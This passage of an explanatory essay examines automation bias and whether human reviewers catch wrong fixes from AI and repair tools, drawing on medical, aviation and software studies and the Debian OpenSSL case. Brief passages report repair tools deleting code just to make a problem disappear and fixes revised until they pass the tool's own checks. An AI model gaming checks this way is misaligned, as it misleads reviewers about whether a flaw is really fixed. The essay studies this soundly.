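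Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, but they had spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the error. One possible explanation is what Manzey and colleagues call "looking but not seeing". Another is that some students noticed the contradiction and trusted the aid anyway. Someone with only a log of which readings were opened could not have distinguished these students from careful ones.

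The best-known evidence for a boundary between analysis and action is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. On average, people with more automation performed better while the aid worked (a rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1) and worse when they had to take over after it broke down (−0.34). The correlations were stronger, at 0.68 and −0.90, in the six experiments where some aids stopped at analysis and others chose an action. The researchers concluded that harm is most likely when automation moves from analysis to choosing an action.

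The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Going by the individual results, only two of the six experiments contributed to it, one by Manzey and colleagues and one from the same laboratory. It also describes how people do the task by hand after the aid has stopped, not whether they follow bad advice from an aid that still seems to work. And in Manzey and colleagues' experiment, performance by hand declined only in the group whose aid had carried out the repairs. Students who had received either a diagnosis alone or recommendations as well improved with practice.

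Jamieson and Skraaning, in an exchange about these experiments, doubt that such data can predict performance in a complex system. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave unpredictably. Most of the 18 experiments used students in a laboratory.

Some people also check a more powerful aid more carefully. Lorenz and colleagues reported in 2002 that participants spent longer checking a diagnosis when the aid would act on it unless they objected. They also coped better when the aid later failed. However, the aid gave them a fixed period to object, so they may just have used the time they had.

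People also don't follow all advice equally. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) describes an earlier study by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc that found no general automation bias, but participants relied more on an algorithm when its negative advice concerned a member of a negatively stereotyped minority. In the 2024 paper's own experiment, 260 people reviewed an algorithm's scores for job applicants. Those with a biased algorithm changed more of its scores, although about 60% of them did not notice the bias. They seem to have corrected some individual mistakes without recognising the pattern. A programmer might similarly be quick to accept a patch that matches an existing hunch about the bug.

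### Prescribing alerts

Plain warnings can also change people's decisions for the worse. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), 120 medical students near the end of their degrees prescribed drugs for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list contained one drug that was clearly dangerous for that patient. The software gave correct alerts for three patients, incorrect alerts for three and no alerts for the other three. The incorrect alerts missed the dangerous drug and warned against a safe one.

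The alerts explained a problem but did not propose a replacement drug. Students could remove the drug or override the alert, and they could check the alert against a standard drug reference. The researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check.

| Alerts | Missed the dangerous drug | Wrongly left out the safe drug | All prescribing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
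| None | 49.1% | 7.4% | 320 |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% | 132 |
| Incorrect | 77.8% | 64.3% | 597 |

Correct alerts reduced total errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. The second figure is probably somewhat too high, because the totals seem to leave out 62 cases in which a planned interruption never happened, 36 of them without alerts. After adjustment for this, incorrect alerts raised the number of errors per patient by about 70%.

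Students missed more dangerous drugs when an alert system stayed silent than when they had no system, presumably because they took the silence to mean the drugs were safe. When the system raised a false alarm, they left out a safe drug in almost two-thirds of cases. These are large effects for a system that only warns. But a prescribing alert has an obvious remedy, leaving out the drug, whereas a programmer who gets a warning about code often has to work out what to change.

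Lyell and colleagues' figures also allow a rough estimate of how reliable an aid must be to reduce the total number of errors. If students behaved as they did in this study, the alerts would do so once they were right for a little over half of patients. So even an aid that strongly biases people can do more good than harm. But this estimate counts every error equally, and one undetected lethal drug matters more than several typing mistakes.

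Neither interruptions nor longer case descriptions changed the amount of bias. This does not fit well with the finding that people defer more to an automated aid when its output is harder to check, which is cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. Manzey and colleagues' results fall in between, as their students checked slightly less thoroughly when checking took more steps, and the drop was largest among those whose aid carried out repairs.

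Hospital staff may eventually react to false alarms in the opposite way. *Deciding with the machine* (Limongi, 2026), an editorial on nursing, describes a nurse who has seen dozens of false sepsis alerts and now dismisses them by reflex. The students in the prescribing experiment saw too few false alarms for this to happen.

### Doctors who edit AI drafts

Editing an AI-written draft is probably the closest medical equivalent to reviewing a patch, because the doctor receives finished work and has to decide whether to send it. Biro and colleagues tested this in 2025 with replies to patients' messages. According to the PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians each received 18 messages with AI-written drafts. The researchers made sure four of the drafts contained errors and examined whether the physicians removed them before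 "sending" the replies.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that all but one of the 20 physicians sent at least one reply containing an error. According to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of them failed to deal with the errors adequately. All 20 were practising doctors working on familiar kinds of messages, and errors were not especially rare, since more than one draft in five was wrong.

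The experiment doesn't show how much of this was automation bias. Measuring that would require a comparison with doctors who wrote their own replies, or who received only a warning about what the reply had to cover. Doctors sometimes make the same omissions unaided. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI-written discharge notes, six of which left something out. When six physicians wrote notes on the same cases by hand, 21 of the 36 notes left out the same item.

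That audit also found one draft that recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the error, and the least experienced left it in. One error is not much evidence, but experience also helped in a larger experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. These drops overstate how much wrong suggestions hurt compared with no suggestion, because they also include the loss of helpful advice.

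Human review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes produced by speech recognition. A garbled word is often obvious on the page, and a clinician who remembers the conversation can compare it with the note. The paper adds that missing information is harder to spot because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. Many bad patches are also missing something, like the incomplete checks that agents added in PatchBench.

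*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies to patients that they were offered. Like a merge rate, this figure does not show whether they checked the drafts they used.

### When pilots should follow the recommendation

The collision-avoidance system in airliners, known as TCAS, is the best counterexample to a general preference for warnings. It uses radio signals to track nearby aircraft and gives pilots two kinds of message. A traffic advisory points out an aircraft that may become a threat, and pilots should not change course on this alone. If the danger grows, the system issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or otherwise adjust vertical speed. This usually comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest.

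On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the jet's collision-avoidance system issued an instruction to climb, but the crew kept descending. The cargo crew also descended, following their own system's instruction. The planes collided, killing all 71 people aboard the two planes.

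Both aircraft would almost certainly have survived if both crews had followed the systems' instructions. The controller was working alone at two stations and did not know that the systems had issued any. The International Civil Aviation Organization later made it explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even when it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Controllers must not interfere until the crew reports that the manoeuvre is over.

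This rule is sound for several reasons. The crew has only seconds to act, so verifying the instruction could use up the time needed to carry it out. The system usually has more current information about the other aircraft's height than the pilots or the controller. It also chooses from a small number of manoeuvres, which engineers have tested on huge numbers of simulated encounters. An unnecessary climb of a few hundred feet normally does very little harm.

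The most important feature is that the two aircraft's systems exchange signals, so that if one crew gets an instruction to climb, the other gets an instruction to descend. Each instruction is safe partly because the other crew is expected to follow theirs. A pilot who overrides the system, even for a sensible reason, can therefore cause a collision. At Überlingen, one crew followed the system and the other followed the controller, which was worse than if both had followed the same one.

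Even here, designers had to improve the recommendation because pilots sometimes misunderstood an instruction to adjust their vertical speed and manoeuvred the wrong way. A later version of the system told them to level off instead, and was better at reversing an instruction when one crew did not comply. The rule that pilots should obey the system depends on designers continuing to improve it and on investigators learning about its failures.

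### How far this applies to code review

Proposed patches meet few of these conditions. A reviewer usually has hours or days, and can reject one patch without making another team's patch dangerous. A program can be changed in countless ways, and no toolmaker has tested its advice on anything like the full range. When attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the reviewer has much less time, but the team can often switch off the affected feature while it checks the patch.

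More time should help, though perhaps less than one would hope. Interruptions made no difference to the medical students, and most of the students misled in the control-room experiment had already looked at the evidence they needed. A programmer can likewise open every changed file and still accept the tool's description of what the change does.

The ability to test is a bigger advantage, because a programmer can run a patch in a sandbox and attack it, while a pilot cannot try out a manoeuvre first. Testing protects against automation bias only if the test could have found the mistake. When a fix has been revised until it passes the tool's own checks, the pass is another automated cue, and reviewers may rely on it as they would on the patch. The best use of the extra time is to run a test that the reviewer chose independently.

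People tend to check less when an aid has rarely failed them, so a more reliable tool can make each remaining mistake harder to catch. But more automation bias does not always mean more bad fixes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one tool's fixes are wrong 40% of the time and reviewers accept a fifth of the wrong ones. Then 8% of all its proposals become bad merges. For a tool that is wrong only 5% of the time, the figure would be 4%, even if reviewers accepted four-fifths of the wrong fixes.

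Reviewers can adjust their trust only if they find out when a tool was wrong. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that an aid's failures affected people more than a run of correct advice did. But their simulator made failures obvious, because the warning light stayed red after a wrong repair. A wrong security patch can close the alert and pass the tests, and the reviewer may count it as another success. This could make automation bias more persistent in code review than in the control room, even though programmers have far more time to check.

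## Can developers tell a wrong fix from a right one?

Developers often fail to recognise a wrong fix once it has passed the tests. Researchers have measured this by giving programmers fixes they knew to be right or wrong. Right fixes usually helped a great deal, but programmers given a wrong fix often did worse than those given none. Most participants were students working on unfamiliar code, and most of the fixes came from repair tools older than today's language models.

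### How a wrong fix affects the repair

*Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids* (Tao, Kim and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which 44 graduate students, 28 software engineers and 23 workers from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk each tried to repair up to five real bugs in Java programs. For each bug, participants received either the name of the faulty method or one of two patches from repair tools. Both patches passed the tests, but people in an earlier survey had ranked one as more acceptable than the other.

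Participants with the higher-ranked patch submitted correct repairs 71% of the time, compared with 48% for those who knew only where the bug was and 33% for those with the lower-ranked patch. One of the lower-ranked patches stopped a loop from crashing by deleting everything inside it.

The ranking shows how good a patch looked, not whether it worked. Cambronero, Shen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches* that only three of the five higher-ranked patches correctly repaired their bug.

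In *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?*, Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun (2024) compared right and wrong fixes directly. They asked 40 students, with a median of six years' programming experience, to repair four bugs each, drawn from nine real faults in Java projects, with about 30 minutes per bug. For one bug, a student had only the project's tests. For the other three, the student also had a suggested fix, which was either the developers' own, a correct one from one of three repair tools, or a wrong one from one of those tools. All the suggestions passed the tests. The researchers did not tell the students which kind they had, but warned them that passing the tests does not prove a bug is fixed.

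| Suggestion | Correct repair | Wrong repair that passed the tests | Repair that failed the tests | No repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Wrong fix from a tool | 8 | 27 | 2 | 3 |
| Correct fix from a tool | 44 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Developers' fix | 39 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows share nine results, because for one bug a tool and the developers had produced the same fix.

A correct suggestion from a tool raised the success rate from 38% to 98%. The paper describes this as a 14,000% increase, but that figure is an odds ratio from a statistical model. With a wrong suggestion, the success rate fell to 20%, though that drop could be due to chance. Wrong suggestions had their clearest effect on the number of wrong repairs that passed the tests, which rose from 6 to 27 out of 40. The students rated the wrong suggestions lower in quality than the correct ones, so some probably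 had doubts and submitted the fix anyway. Eladawy and colleagues found no evidence that experienced students were better at recognising wrong suggestions.

These counts give a rough idea of how reliable a tool needs to be. If other developers behaved like these students, suggestions would increase the number of correct repairs once about 23% of the suggestions were correct. They would also increase the number of wrong repairs that pass the tests, unless at least 78% of the suggestions were correct. With a tool that is right half the time, developers would repair 59% of bugs correctly, up from 38% without suggestions, and would give 34% a wrong repair that passes the tests, up from 15%.

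Some current tools seem to fall between these two thresholds. In the Northwestern study, about two-thirds of the Claude Opus 4.7 patches that stopped a crash also passed the developer's test. A team that relied on such a tool as heavily as these students did would fix more bugs, but would also mark more bugs as fixed when they weren't. That could be a good tradeoff for ordinary faults, like the nine in this experiment, but a bad one for security flaws, where false assurance is more dangerous.

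### More time, but not much more doubt

People can spend longer judging a wrong patch than a correct one and still accept it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Program Repair*, had 20 students from graduate-level classes repair eight Java bugs with different kinds of help. Those who received a patch from a repair tool also judged whether it was correct. They recognised 21 of 23 correct patches but only 5 of 21 wrong ones, although they spent an average of 10.3 minutes on each wrong patch and 7.3 on each correct one.

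The students scored high on correct patches mostly because they tended to accept patches, whether right or wrong. Assuming that anyone who failed to recognise a wrong patch called it correct, they accepted 91% of the correct patches and 76% of the wrong ones. With only 44 judgements, that gap could easily be due to chance. Seeing a wrong patch also made the students' own repairs worse. Only 23% of those repairs were correct, compared with about 70% when the students knew only where the bug was.

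Offering several patches may not help. Cambronero and colleagues gave 12 doctoral students at MIT two bugs in C programs to repair. Half of the students were told only which line contained each bug. The other half also received five patches per bug, all of which passed the tests, though only one was correct. The students with patches submitted roughly as many correct repairs as the others and took about as long. Most students with patches submitted one of the five, usually a wrong one. Six people per group is too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

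The students were also reluctant to consider patches that removed code. One bug was in a PHP function that compares strings, and the correct patch disabled a whole step. Students spent only about 3% of their time on patches like this. Their suspicion was understandable, since repair tools sometimes delete code just to make a problem disappear, as Sorald and Buttercup did. But one bug in Zhang and colleagues' experiment required only a deletion, and students repaired it only when a tool's report had suggested one.

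### Judging security patches in Amsterdam

An experiment at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, published in 2024, tested whether people can judge security patches. The researchers published their hypotheses and methods in advance, so they could not adjust either to suit the results. They analysed data from 72 master's students in computer science, 77% of whom had no experience of security testing.

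After some training, the students reviewed patches for seven known vulnerabilities in open-source Java projects. For each vulnerability, their code editor highlighted the faulty line and showed up to five patches from different repair tools, all of which had passed the tests. The students classified each patch as correct, partly correct or wrong, and chose one to adopt.

The researchers compared these answers with experts' judgements. A correct patch removed the vulnerability and kept the program working. A partly correct one removed the vulnerability but could break something else, like the defensive PHP fix that replaced a crash with an error. A wrong patch passed the tests but drastically changed the program's behaviour.

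| Experts' judgement | Share that students called correct |
|---|---|
| Correct | 24% |
| Partly correct | 7% |
| Wrong | 11% |

Students recognised 43% of the wrong patches as wrong, but only 24% of the correct patches as correct. Guessing at random among the three answers would have got about a third of each right. The researchers had predicted that wrong patches would be easier to recognise, and they took the result as a sign that code review might work well.

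That reading seems too optimistic. The students called few patches of any kind correct, so they would have rejected many wrong ones even without being able to recognize them. They did show some skill, calling correct patches correct about twice as often as they called wrong ones correct. But the gap was only 13 percentage points, close to the 15-point gap in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where students accepted most patches. The two groups differed far more in how readily they accepted patches than in how well they distinguished correct patches from wrong ones.

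The students' comments help explain the errors. For one vulnerability, three of the five patches correctly removed a loop that served no purpose. Some students recognized this, but others rejected the patches because they thought necessary code was missing. A partly correct patch could still be useful, and one student described such a change as a good start. The experiment did not test whether students could have corrected such patches.

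### The effect of a "security tool" label

In the second part of the Amsterdam experiment, the researchers told the students that one of the tools specialised in security. They correctly named SeqTrans to one group and falsely named a general-purpose tool to the other. The students could then change which patches they had adopted.

In both groups, more students adopted patches from the tool with the security label. The two groups heard the label applied to different tools, so the label itself must have had an effect. Even the true label was a poor guide to better patches, because SeqTrans, the tool it described, had produced a correct patch for only one of the seven vulnerabilities. In the group that heard the true label, students switched from one wrong patch to another 36 times and from a correct patch to a wrong one 17 times.

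The researchers call this authority bias. The students may have been acting reasonably, since people who cannot judge a patch themselves have some reason to trust a specialist. They were also asked to reconsider straight after seeing the label, which may have implied that it should matter. Many students changed nothing. The researchers expected true and false labels to cause the same number of switches, but the results were too uncertain to confirm this.

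Developers may underestimate how much a tool's reputation affects them. In a survey by Noller and colleagues, only 9 of 103 developers mentioned reputation as a possible influence on their trust in a patch.

Studies of whether programmers trust human or automated code repairs more have had mixed results. In 2020, Alarcon and colleagues asked 51 experienced programmers to assess code repairs. The programmers reported more trust, and more willingness to reuse the code, when they believed a person had made the repair. In 2019, Ryan and colleagues found that inexperienced developers considered automated repairs more trustworthy than human ones, but found no significant difference between experienced and inexperienced developers in their intention to trust the repair program.

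Labelling code as written by a language model can also change what reviewers look for. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study, found that 12 participants (37.5%) applied different criteria to code with that label. Those who trusted AI more expected fewer logical errors and more problems with quality or consistency, while those who trusted it less concentrated on checking the logic. A wrong security fix usually has a logical error, so the reviewers who trust AI most may be looking for the wrong kind of problem.

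Reviewers also use what they know about a colleague to decide how closely to check a change. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) describes trust in code review as resting partly on shared context and identifiable contributors. One participant thought AI might make review more complex for this reason. A reviewer who knows that a colleague is careful about database queries has some reason to trust that colleague's next query. The reviewer may have no comparable record for an AI agent, especially if its model changes every few months.

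### When there is only a warning

People also choose wrong fixes when a tool gives them a warning without a patch. In *Security Notifications in Static Analysis Tools*, Tahaei, Vaniea and colleagues (2021) showed four pieces of vulnerable code to 132 people who knew Java. The flaws were SQL injection, a hard-coded password, obsolete encryption and the logging of sensitive data. Some participants saw SonarQube's warnings, some saw SpotBugs' warnings, and the rest learned only which line was vulnerable. They then picked a fix from four versions of the code, only one of which was safe.

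| Information about the flaw | Participants who made at least one wrong correction |
|---|---|
| Line number only | 96% |
| SonarQube's warning | 86% |
| SpotBugs' warning | 67% |

The percentages sound worse than they are because they count anyone who made at least one mistake in four questions. If everyone had a 64% chance of answering each question correctly, about 83% would make at least one mistake, which matches the overall figure. SpotBugs' warnings helped, but mostly with the logging flaw, and SonarQube's had no clear effect. Experience made a larger difference. The odds of choosing the safe version were around four times as high for people with at least six years of software development experience as for those with a year or less.

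This experiment only partly tests warnings without fixes, because participants chose from ready-made corrections. With a real warning, many would have had to write the repair themselves or leave the flaw unfixed. In Eladawy and colleagues' experiment, 15 of the 40 attempts without a suggestion ended with no repair, but nobody would have marked those bugs as solved.

### Experiments with language models

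Language models can explain their patches and answer questions about them, which older repair tools could not. A good explanation might help a reviewer notice a mistake, but one that is confident and wrong might hide it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that studies of trust in AI code generation mainly cover developers who use AI while programming, rather than reviewers who judge a finished change.

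*Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) summarises several experiments that reached different conclusions about the security of code written with AI. Perry and colleagues found that people using an early OpenAI model wrote less secure code on four of five tasks, yet rated it as more secure. Sandoval and colleagues found only marginal differences on a task in C. Asare and colleagues found that GitHub Copilot improved security on the harder of two problems.

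Two other studies bear more closely on whether people accept bad fixes. Serafini and colleagues had 76 people use a version of ChatGPT manipulated to recommend MD5, an outdated and insecure function. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompts stopped people from relying on it too much. Steenhoek and colleagues watched 17 professional developers use an AI tool that finds and repairs vulnerabilities. They considered only 25% of its fixes useful without significant problems. Many of the fixes contained placeholders instead of working code, which are much easier to notice than subtle mistakes.

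Biolo and colleagues have designed an experiment in which developers repair vulnerabilities in Python programs with or without a language model. Participants can run a visible set of tests, but the researchers also run hidden tests that try other attacks. A patch that passes the visible functional tests but fails any of the security tests counts as a "fake fix".

The researchers have so far reported a pilot with eight doctoral students, who used the small model GPT-4o mini. Working by hand, the students produced 7 secure repairs and 2 fake fixes in 16 attempts. With the model, they produced 8 secure repairs and no fake fixes. The researchers had expected the opposite, but the pilot is far too small to support a conclusion. Participants said they trusted the model's output and checked it little because they did not understand the vulnerabilities well. The main study will recruit 60 freelance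 developers.

### Does reviewing a fix take as much understanding as writing one?

1Password's researchers say that judging a patch for a complex flaw takes about as much understanding as writing one. If they are right, developers who are given a fix for such a flaw have less code to write but still need to do most of the thinking to judge it.

Eladawy and colleagues' results seem at first to contradict their argument. Without a suggestion, only 15 of 40 students produced a correct repair, averaging 24.9 minutes per bug. With a correct suggestion from a tool, nearly all succeeded, averaging 19.6 minutes. Many students were able to use a repair they could not have written in time.

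But students can accept a correct patch without being able to judge it, and most also accepted wrong patches. Only 8 of the 40 students given a wrong suggestion submitted a correct repair, about half as many as with no suggestion. If judging a patch were much easier than writing one, most students who could have fixed the bug alone should have rejected the wrong suggestion and written their own repair, but some seem to have been misled. Students given wrong suggestions also saved almost no time, averaging 23.5 minutes per bug.

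Cambronero and colleagues' recordings also support 1Password's argument. The students spent only 21% of their time looking at the patches. They spent most of the rest reading the program and its tests and working out what the code was supposed to do, which they would also have needed to do to write a repair themselves.

The argument is weaker when a reviewer only needs to show that a patch is wrong, because one successful attack is enough. Showing that a patch is correct requires a good understanding of everything it affects. A reviewer who knows that SQL keywords are not case-sensitive can reject the online shop's first fix in seconds, without knowing how to write the second. For a complex flaw, finding a successful attack may require nearly as much knowledge as writing the repair.

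### Meta's trial of AI fixes in code review

Even when people know what a fix should do, checking it takes time. At Meta, engineers review one another's code changes and leave comments asking for improvements. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that turns these comments into proposed patches. In late 2024, Meta ran two randomised trials comparing reviews with patches from GPT-4o to reviews without AI patches.

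In the first trial, both the code's author and the reviewer saw the patches. In the second, the author still saw them, but the reviewer had to click to open them.

| Change compared with no AI patches | Reviewer saw the patches | Patches collapsed for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Time waiting for or under review | +5.5% | +0.4% |
| Time reviewers spent looking at the change | +6.7% | +1.2% |
| Total time until the change was closed | +3.0% | +0.3% |

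Only the first two increases in the first trial were statistically significant. Reviewers told the company that they felt they had to read and check the AI patches before approving a change. Checking them took extra time even though the reviewers had written the comments and already knew what each patch was supposed to do. Collapsing the patches removed most of the extra time without making authors noticeably less likely to use them. In both trials, authors applied patches for about 11% of the comments that called for a code change.

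Meta treated the extra time as a harm, but the trials measured only time, not whether the final code was correct. If the reviewers were catching bad patches, some of that time was well spent. Meta still requires engineers to review every change, but with the patches collapsed, the author was often the first person to judge them. The author may understand the problem less well than the reviewer who pointed it out.

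Pressure on reviewers has since grown. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that engineers and AI tools are producing code faster than people can review it. Meta now uses a system called RADAR to automatically review some changes that appear low-risk. Its median review took 35% less time than the median human review, although low-risk changes would probably have been quicker to review anyway. If this approach spreads, people will review fewer routine fixes, and a larger share of their reviews will be of complicated fixes, which take the most understanding to judge.

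## Who is accountable for a fix that a tool wrote and a person approved?

Suppose the online shop's programmer approves the fix that deletes the word OR, and an attacker later copies every customer's orders. People will ask what caused the leak, who has to explain it and put it right, and who has to pay. The answers can differ, and a tool that writes fixes complicates all three questions.

When an approved fix causes harm, the tool and the approver have both contributed to it. Camargo (2026), in *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, imagines a developer who skims an AI-written change and approves it. The change divides by zero, the program fails, and a student cannot enrol. Camargo argues that the model produced the faulty expression even though the developer reviewed it, and that responsibility for the failure is a separate question. But the failure also depended on the developer's approval.

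When a fix fails, someone at the company has to explain the failure and repair it. If a person wrote the fix, that is usually their job, because they know why the code looks the way it does. A language model can produce an explanation on request, but it has no job or reputation to lose and may keep no memory of the work. The duty therefore passes to the person who approved the fix, who may know only that the tests passed.

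Claims for compensation are mostly against companies, because a model has no money or legal standing and an employee who approves a bad change rarely pays for it personally. The customers would probably seek compensation from the shop, which might then try to recover its losses from the tool's maker.

### Debian's predictable keys

One of the best-documented bad fixes began with a tool's warning, but people made every decision that followed. It happened in Debian, a free operating system whose volunteers package software that other projects write, including OpenSSL, a library that many programs use for encryption. To create keys that nobody can guess, OpenSSL keeps a pool of unpredictable data and mixes in more from sources such as the operating system's random-number device.

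In April 2006 a user, Richard Kettlewell, reported warnings from Valgrind, a tool that checks running programs for memory errors. OpenSSL was reading uninitialised memory, where the program had not yet stored anything. That is usually a mistake, but OpenSSL's developers did it deliberately because whatever was left in the memory might make its pool of random data slightly harder to predict. The warnings were accurate, but they did not indicate a security flaw.

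Kurt Roeckx, who maintained the package for Debian, traced the warnings to a line of code, `MD_Update(&m,buf,j);`, that appeared in two functions:

| Function | What the line did there | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Adds data to the pool | Mixed in whatever a program supplied, including data from the random-number device | Cut the pool off from almost all unpredictable data |
| Hands out random bytes | Mixed in the old contents of the memory that was about to receive the output | Almost none |

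OpenSSL already had a setting, PURIFY, that switched off the harmless line for people who used tools like Valgrind.

On 1 May, Roeckx asked OpenSSL's development mailing list about removing both lines. *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (Cox, 2008) reproduces the exchange. Roeckx wrote that the pool might receive less randomness, but that he had "no idea what effect this really has". Someone with an OpenSSL address answered, "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." A second person reported that the PURIFY setting had silenced the warnings and agreed that leaving out the uninitialised memory helped, and Roeckx removed both lines.

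The only unpredictable input left was the process ID, a number that the operating system gives each running program. As a result, Debian systems could generate only 32,767 different keys of a given type and size for SSH, a standard way to log in to another computer, and an attacker could produce them all in advance. OpenSSL was supposed to return an error if it had collected too little randomness, but this safeguard failed because the damaged function kept raising its estimate of how much it had collected.

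Tests would probably not have caught the flaw. Cox could not think of a plausible one that would have, because each program's output still looked random on its own. The problem appeared only when two programs produced the same supposedly random data. According to a reader's comment under Cox's article, Luciano Bello discovered it by accident when he needed many prime numbers and kept getting duplicates.

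Debian's *valgrind-clean the RNG* (2006), the record of Kettlewell's report, lists the problem as fixed on 14 May 2006. Debian's security advisory, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008), dates the first vulnerable version to 17 September 2006. Debian published the advisory on 13 May 2008, so the keys had been guessable for about 20 months.

Restoring the line did not repair keys that people had already made, so Weimer advised users to recreate every key the faulty versions had generated. Computers that had never run Debian were also at risk if a user had copied a weak key to them (Edge, 2008, *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects*). Debian suspended key-based logins on its own machines and reset all their passwords. Sixteen years later, Böck checked 355,055 published keys for signing email and found 855 still vulnerable (Böck, 2024, *16 years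 of CVE-2008-0166*). The affected addresses included some at Cisco, Oracle and 1Password.

### Dividing responsibility for the Debian fix

OpenSSL developer Ben Laurie blamed Debian for the flaw on the day Debian announced it. In *The perils of security tools*, Laurie (2008) argues that Debian should have sent its patch to the OpenSSL team, who would have laughed and then explained what a terrible idea it was. His advice to anyone who repairs software is to "never fix a bug you don't understand".

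Laurie was right that Roeckx should have submitted the actual patch. But Laurie's post doesn't mention that Roeckx had first asked on OpenSSL's development list. Laurie later maintained that this was the wrong place to ask. *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation* (Edge, 2008) found that OpenSSL's website described the list as the place to discuss the library's development, and that the address Laurie preferred did not appear in the project's documentation.

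Laurie's rule is also harder to follow than it sounds. *Thoughtfulness on the OpenSSL bug* objects that people sometimes believe they understand code when they don't. Roeckx knew he didn't understand the code and asked the people who should have, which is what most programmers would want a colleague to do, but he then treated two short emails as enough.

It is still arguable whether those emails amounted to approval. One reader commented under Edge's article on the flaw's effects that everyone who signs off on a bad patch shares the blame, and another replied that nobody had signed off on anything. Cox originally read the OpenSSL developer's answer as permission to remove the lines from the released version, but later conceded to a reader that it might have referred only to temporary debugging changes. He thought the developers probably answered without looking at the code, and that a mailing-list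 discussion is no substitute for a code review.

A proper review might have caught the mistake. Perrier (2008), in *something obvious*, quotes a critic who noticed that, after the change, the function for adding data no longer used the data it was given. But the mistake may have been easier to miss than it seems in hindsight. Hudson (2008), in *The actual change*, says he missed the difference between the two identical lines on his first reading, although he knew OpenSSL well and read the patch after the announcement, when he already knew it was disastrous. He thought it fairly pointless to assign blame.

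The table separates each participant's part in the harm from their ability to answer for it:

| Participant | Part in causing the harm | Able to explain and repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Valgrind | Gave an accurate warning about deliberate behaviour | No |
| Roeckx | Chose, wrote and released the change | Yes |
| The OpenSSL developer who replied | Encouraged the change, probably without reading the code | Partly, though he may not have known he was reviewing a release |
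| OpenSSL as a project | Used a confusing trick and did not document it | Yes |
| Debian as a project | Let a change to encryption code through without a formal second review | Yes |

Roeckx played the largest part, but anyone in the last four rows could have prevented the harm. Debian gives its software away without a warranty, so people who had to replace their keys were unlikely to recover the cost.

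The Debian case also shows that people can be held accountable without being punished. A commenter on Edge's other article complained that Roeckx kept his role as OpenSSL maintainer and became Debian's secretary in 2009. Keeping him arguably made sense, since few people had better reason to be careful with that code. An AI agent that makes the same mistake gains no such lasting caution unless somebody changes its instructions or retrains the model.

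If a tool had written the patch, Roeckx would have been its reviewer. He would have seen two deleted lines, no more warnings and probably a confident explanation. The tool might have taken the PURIFY setting into account and produced a better fix. But if it had made the same mistake, perhaps nobody would have written to OpenSSL. Roeckx asked because he had to choose the change himself and knew he was unsure of it. The harm still happened, but his question had given other people a chance to prevent it.

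### What developers feel they owe each other

Code review normally involves two people who can hold each other to account. For *Accountability in Code Review*, Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025) interviewed 16 software engineers about why they feel accountable for the quality of their code, then observed groups reviewing code with colleagues and with a language model. The engineers cited personal standards, professional integrity, pride in their work and concern for their reputation. In reviews between colleagues, their individual sense of accountability became shared. Reviewing with the language model disrupted this process because nobody can be accountable to a model.

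*Engagement in Code Review* (Alami et al., 2025) compares accountability between colleagues to a social contract. Engineers who worked with a language model still felt accountable, but to their own professional standards rather than to other people. Some were happy to take the model's advice if it improved the code.

In both studies, the model reviewed code that a person had written. A fixing tool reverses these roles, so the findings apply to it only indirectly. In both cases, though, the author and reviewer lack the relationship that two colleagues would have. A reviewer who approves a colleague's careless patch may have to face that colleague, and the author knows it. When a model is the author, only the reviewer has a reputation at stake. A conscientious reviewer may check just as carefully, but the team now relies on one person's standards instead of two people's.

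In *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, a survey of 100 developers at five companies, almost all respondents expected language models to take an active part in code review within five years. The researchers see a long-term risk that this will erode accountability and people's understanding of the code, but the survey did not measure any such decline.

Well-known programmers generally insist that the person remains responsible. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) collects several such statements. Armin Ronacher treats every line as his own responsibility, and Simon Willison calls it a dereliction of duty to deliver code without proof that it works. The paper also includes a developer who admits to watching the agent's output go by without reading most of the code. Someone who works that way can still accept responsibility for a mistake afterwards, but that doesn't help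 find it beforehand.

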